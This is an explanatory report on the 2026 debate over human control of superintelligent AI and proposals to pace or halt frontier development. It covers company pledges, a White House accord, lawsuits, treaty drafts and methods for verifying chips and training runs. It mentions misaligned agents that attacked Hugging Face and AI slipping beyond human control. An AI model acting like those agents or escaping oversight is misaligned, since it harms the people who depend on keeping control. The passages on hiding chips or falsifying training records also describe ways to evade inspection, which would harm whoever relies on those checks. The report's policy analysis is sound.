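AI leaders were already arguing in public about how much authority people should give to AI when Mills's article appeared on 25 November. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken out against giving up human control.

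Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his reply, most of which thezvi reproduces, he argues that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he writes, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", and he rejects government by AI for the same reason. He distinguishes this from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

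Amodei distinguishes between an AI doing a task and an AI governing. Quarantining a faulty agent on a company's network would be a task, but ending the use of AI everywhere would be governing, even if the AI gave up its power immediately afterwards. His argument against autocracy would apply to such an AI, although autocrats don't usually give up power so quickly.

People might lose the ability to choose without anyone deciding that they should. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving its author's own views, describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture goods better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, competition will push them to stop interfering. If the same thing happens across the economy, people may have little say over whether AI continues. The principle of leaving that decision to people would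 then be impossible to follow, which is a reason to settle the matter early.

OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the reasoning is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to promise the same.

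Thezvi goes further and argues that every plan for avoiding a handover is at least as bad as a handover, except not building superintelligent AI at all. On that view, people would have to make the decision before any AI could make it for them. OpenAI's promise binds only OpenAI, and the company says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

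## Can companies and states agree to slow down or stop?

OpenAI's promise would mean more if its rivals had to keep it too. During 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies began publicly asking for limits that would apply to all of them. By early December they had signed an agreement about safety checks, but it didn't limit how fast they could develop AI.

### The calls to slow down

In late July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. They said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing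 the whole field. According to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence lab.

The letter asked for the means to slow AI down later, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, although Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, presented it as an appeal to slow down. People could therefore sign it without thinking that the time to slow down had come. This probably helped to attract signatures, but we can't tell how many of the signatories would support an actual slowdown.

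Amodei did call for one on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Under his proposal, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. First, every leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

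The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could also make the second step easier, because companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can sustain a slower pace only if each quickly learns when another cheats.

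Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement with China is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks an agreement to test models before release would be harder to reach, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Those treaties reduced the possible destruction but left each country able to deter an attack.

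Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support on the day the essay appeared. Altman also said that OpenAI would admit evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Business Standard. Chinese state media were also hostile. The *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

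### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
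- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the others.

The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, although according to its text, laws might eventually be sensible.

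The accord doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard notes, so each company can choose its own auditor. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out shared standards, which could make the testing more uniform.

On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates for some of this work, CNA reports in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. A federal task force that Trump announced in October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due in early February.

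### The lawsuits

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors not to compete. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and asked to represent subscribers across the United States. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would give customers less for their money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

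The plaintiffs rely heavily on the public replies to Amodei's essay and also cite the July letter. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that they don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down. Three executives praising a rival's essay is fairly weak evidence of a deal, since American courts usually require more evidence than similar behavior among rivals. The suit could still discourage companies from discussing actual limits.

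The law is most permissive when a company slows down on its own, which is the least effective kind of slowdown. In Gan's model of three racing companies, one that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making a private agreement.

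In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger.

### What the companies have done by themselves

Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company said no safety incident prompted the delay, and that it had used the time to move staff into security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. Smaller research projects have continued, which will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*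 (2026).

The new 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a model to improve later ones has drawn more criticism. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver must stop, and that Anthropic has offered to slow down to 85.

Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 12 weeks in total. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add about 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that he thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Both totals assume that the waits delay the work, but a company could keep using its previous model for research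 in the meantime, and that model might be nearly as good.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to UA.News, companies would have to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. A regulator could forbid the release of a model that was too dangerous.

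METR, an evaluator that began assessing Anthropic under an October agreement, has already found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much.

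OpenAI prefers limits based on capability rather than time. People Matters describes its proposal in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to compare models on a common scale. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that typically gives the next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Companies would need to agree on test material and a way to adjust for differences in how their models divide up text. Perplexity is also a poor measure of skills, such as hacking, that a model learns later by practising tasks, so a limit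 based on it alone would miss some of the most dangerous progress.

### Two plans for a longer delay

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants to stop the development of superintelligence for now. Aaron Scher and three colleagues there drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in 2025. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the training of new models and research that could lead to superintelligence, but people could keep using existing AI.

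The draft's limits are in FLOP, the number of elementary calculations a computer performs. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would begin at roughly a twentieth of the computation that outside researchers estimate was used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. For further training of an existing model, the ban would begin at 10^23 FLOP.

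Owners would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The limit is low enough that someone with a small unregistered cluster could break the ban only very slowly. An H100 might manage 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, so 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

If a country broke the agreement or tried to build superintelligence outside it, coalition members could respond with sanctions or, in extreme cases, sabotage or military force. The limits would last until AI development could continue without the risk of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that new AI methods could weaken it and that governments lacked the political will.

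The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, proposes a slowdown in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast, but considers the plan plausible enough to aim for.

In Plan A, countries keep building data centres but hold back improvements in algorithms, the methods by which AI learns. Researchers have to make their ideas public. According to one reader's summary, the project expects the treaty to break down eventually, so the delay is worthwhile only if alignment research advances faster than AI in general while the treaty lasts.

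| | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | halt progress towards superintelligence | delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 |
| **Computing power** | strict caps on training, with larger clusters under inspection | continues to grow |
| **Research** | coalition bans dangerous work | slower progress on algorithms, with findings made public |
| **When it ends** | when development no longer risks catastrophe | 2040 in the scenario, though the treaty could fail sooner |
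| **Authors' view of its chances** | technically sufficient in 2025, but without political support | plausible enough to aim for |

Continuing to add computing power is risky. If the treaty broke down in, say, 2036, both countries would have far more chips than they do now, and whichever moved faster could use them at once. A reader who had worked on the scenario's publication preferred a variant that tightly restricts the supply of chips, so that algorithms also improve more slowly. He thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

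The AI Futures Project also offers a stricter option, Plan S, which aims for a delay of more than 25 years. A co-author of the scenario told readers that Plan S was a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A. So the two organisations are closer than the table suggests, and they differ mainly over how much a delay of about a decade could achieve.

### How would anyone check?

Neither country would stop because the other promised to. Both plans therefore need inspectors, and the inspectors' job begins with the number of chips.

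Chips are a good thing to count because few factories make the best ones. A factory could give each chip a serial number and record its buyer, and owners could report where each chip is and when it breaks or is transferred. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and ask to see a random sample of the chips recorded there. If the owner had secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere, a check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

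Chips already in use are harder to track, particularly the hundreds of thousands or more that smugglers have taken into China. Even 1% of the world's AI computing power, about 170,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 10^24 calculations in about four hours and 10^26 in about 17 days. A cap on training therefore depends on counting nearly all of the chips.

Inspecting known data centres is easier. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment, and electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips are inside. Inspectors can visit to confirm the number. But a data centre looks much the same whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

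To tell the difference, inspectors need evidence of what the chips have calculated. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change. The developer would keep a record of the training data and code. Inspectors would later repeat a short, randomly chosen stretch of the training and check whether the result matched the stored fingerprint. It should not match if the developer had falsified the record to hide what it trained.

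Inspectors need to repeat only a random sample of the run. If a developer falsified 5% of a run, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding a false part. The developer could keep its secrets if the checks took place on a sealed computer that both sides trusted and that reported only whether the results matched.

That sealed computer is difficult to build because each side would suspect the other of tampering with it. The repeated calculation may also differ slightly from the original even if nobody cheated. Checking has recently become harder because much of today's training is reinforcement learning, most of which looks like ordinary use from outside. Inspectors would therefore also have to check the computers that were supposedly just serving customers.

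A secret project's power use could also give it away. At the average efficiency of AI chips in early 2026, 170,000 H100-equivalents would need over 100 megawatts, about 2% of what New York City uses. Spies and satellites have a reasonable chance of noticing that much power use at one site, but less chance if the owner spreads the chips over fifty factories and universities.

A secret project may be easier to detect through its staff than through its buildings. If it needs 500 staff and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, it has a 99% chance of being exposed that year. With 50 staff, the chance is only 39%. Fear of punishment would lower both figures. AI also makes detection through staff harder, since a project whose AI agents do most of the research needs fewer people.

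| Task | What exists in late 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | sales records and export controls | a shared register that includes chips already sold |
| Inspecting data centres | satellite pictures and estimates of power use | a right for foreign inspectors to enter |
| Checking what chips run | outside evaluators at Anthropic | a method that rival countries would trust |
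| Finding secret projects | intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | an agreed way to demand an inspection |

The evaluators are the closest existing thing to inspectors, but they work by invitation in American companies. Letting a Chinese official into Anthropic, or an American one into a Chinese company, would be a much bigger step. The employees who signed the July letter said the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. The American and Chinese governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but neither side can use it to verify that the other is keeping to a limit.

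### Who would keep the lead?

Even if inspection worked perfectly, the United States and China would still have to argue over the terms. If the follower is eight months behind the leader and both agree to go at half speed, the follower will need 16 months to reach the leader's present position. Halving the speed therefore keeps the leader's advantage in capability the same but doubles its lead in time. A ceiling on capability would erase the lead, because the leader would have to wait at the ceiling and the follower would reach it eight months later.

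The United States has reason to prefer a limit on the speed of AI progress, while China has reason to prefer a ceiling on capabilities. Amodei compares such an agreement to missile treaties but doesn't address this difference. The caps on missiles worked between two countries with roughly similar arsenals, so neither had to accept second place. Amodei also wants to keep export controls while the United States seeks cooperation, so China would have to accept both limits on its progress and a continuing shortage of chips.

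He replies that slowing down from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. That seems right for the leader, and China might also accept a bad deal if its government came to fear losing control of its own AI. But if that fear is weak, inspection alone won't produce an agreement. The United States would probably have to offer something China wants, such as chips that inspectors could track, and Amodei's plan doesn't allow that.

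MIRI's limits partly avoid the problem because they are so far below what either country can already do that neither could pull ahead by training new models. The United States would still have the better existing models. A government that valued its lead above everything else would also have the most to lose from a halt, which may be why Trump's objection is harder to answer than any technical one.

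### Would limits protect the biggest companies?

The *Global Times* accused Amodei of seeking a regulatory monopoly, and some Americans suspect the same. The Indian Express notes in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he published his first essay. A company that already has a leading model may welcome rules that make it harder for others to build one. Large companies can also afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones.

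How far this applies depends on the rule. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only models that advance the frontier, so if the law adopted the same test, a company that was catching up wouldn't have to wait. Requiring every developer to pay for an outside audit would be more likely to favour the leaders. MIRI's limit on clusters would affect many universities and small businesses, because both can afford 16 H100s, but they could continue their work in a monitored facility.

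OpenAI argues that the industry needs common standards so that companies that put safety first don't lose out to those that don't. This is a good argument for having standards, but it gives little reason to let the companies write them. Amodei himself says that nobody should rely solely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. Both positions would cost Anthropic money, which counts somewhat in his favour.

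### Better algorithms and hidden projects

A limit on computing power becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, close to what researchers measured for language models up to 2023. After a little over four years, a training run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what 10^26 achieves now. The limit would still slow developers, but it would no longer prevent them from reaching today's frontier.

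This is why MIRI wants to ban some research and why Plan A tries to limit algorithmic progress. One reader of Plan A thought it didn't do nearly enough. He expects that if researchers can communicate freely, they will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He would prefer to close the laboratories, but would at least forbid researchers to publish advances, and he points out that the United States has long restricted what people can publish about nuclear weapons and military radar. Much of the modern AI boom builds on a 2017 paper that Google's researchers published openly.

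Another reader thought that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, because researchers need big experiments to find out what works. If a cap on computing power slowed that progress to a tenth, the four years in the example above would become about 42. A small laboratory might still discover something new by chance, but governments could plan around a limit that lasted for decades.

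Secrecy might also make the agreement less stable. Suppose American and Chinese officials watch each other's laboratories and together find a very efficient algorithm, which they keep from everyone else. Each government could then run it on a few hidden chips without the other noticing. The agreement would hold only if both governments were so worried about misalignment that each refused to use the algorithm even if it suspected the other of using it. The reader who wanted secrecy accepted that such a discovery would be terrible news, and valued the restrictions mainly because they would delay it.

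One Plan A author replied that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and companies' safety arguments, but was open to stricter measures if governments were willing and could limit the harm. Publishing a breakthrough, however, lets anyone with enough chips use it. Neither policy is safe for long once an efficient algorithm exists, so the strength of either plan depends on how many chips are still uncounted at that point.

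### What does waiting cost?

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a long delay will lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. Both plans would reduce this harm by letting people keep using existing AI, and his own version of pacing allows progress to continue. But existing models may not be good enough to find the cures that stronger models would.

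About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. About 8 billion people are alive, so counting only their lives, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Plan A's ten-year delay would have to lower it by more than 0.75 points, and a 25-year halt by more than about 1.9.

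These reductions are small if you estimate the chance of extinction at 10%, but impossible if you estimate it at one in ten thousand. They also have to come from what people do during the delay. If alignment research made no progress in a ten-year delay, and a race followed with ten years' worth of extra chips, the delay could lead to 60 million deaths and leave the danger as great as before.
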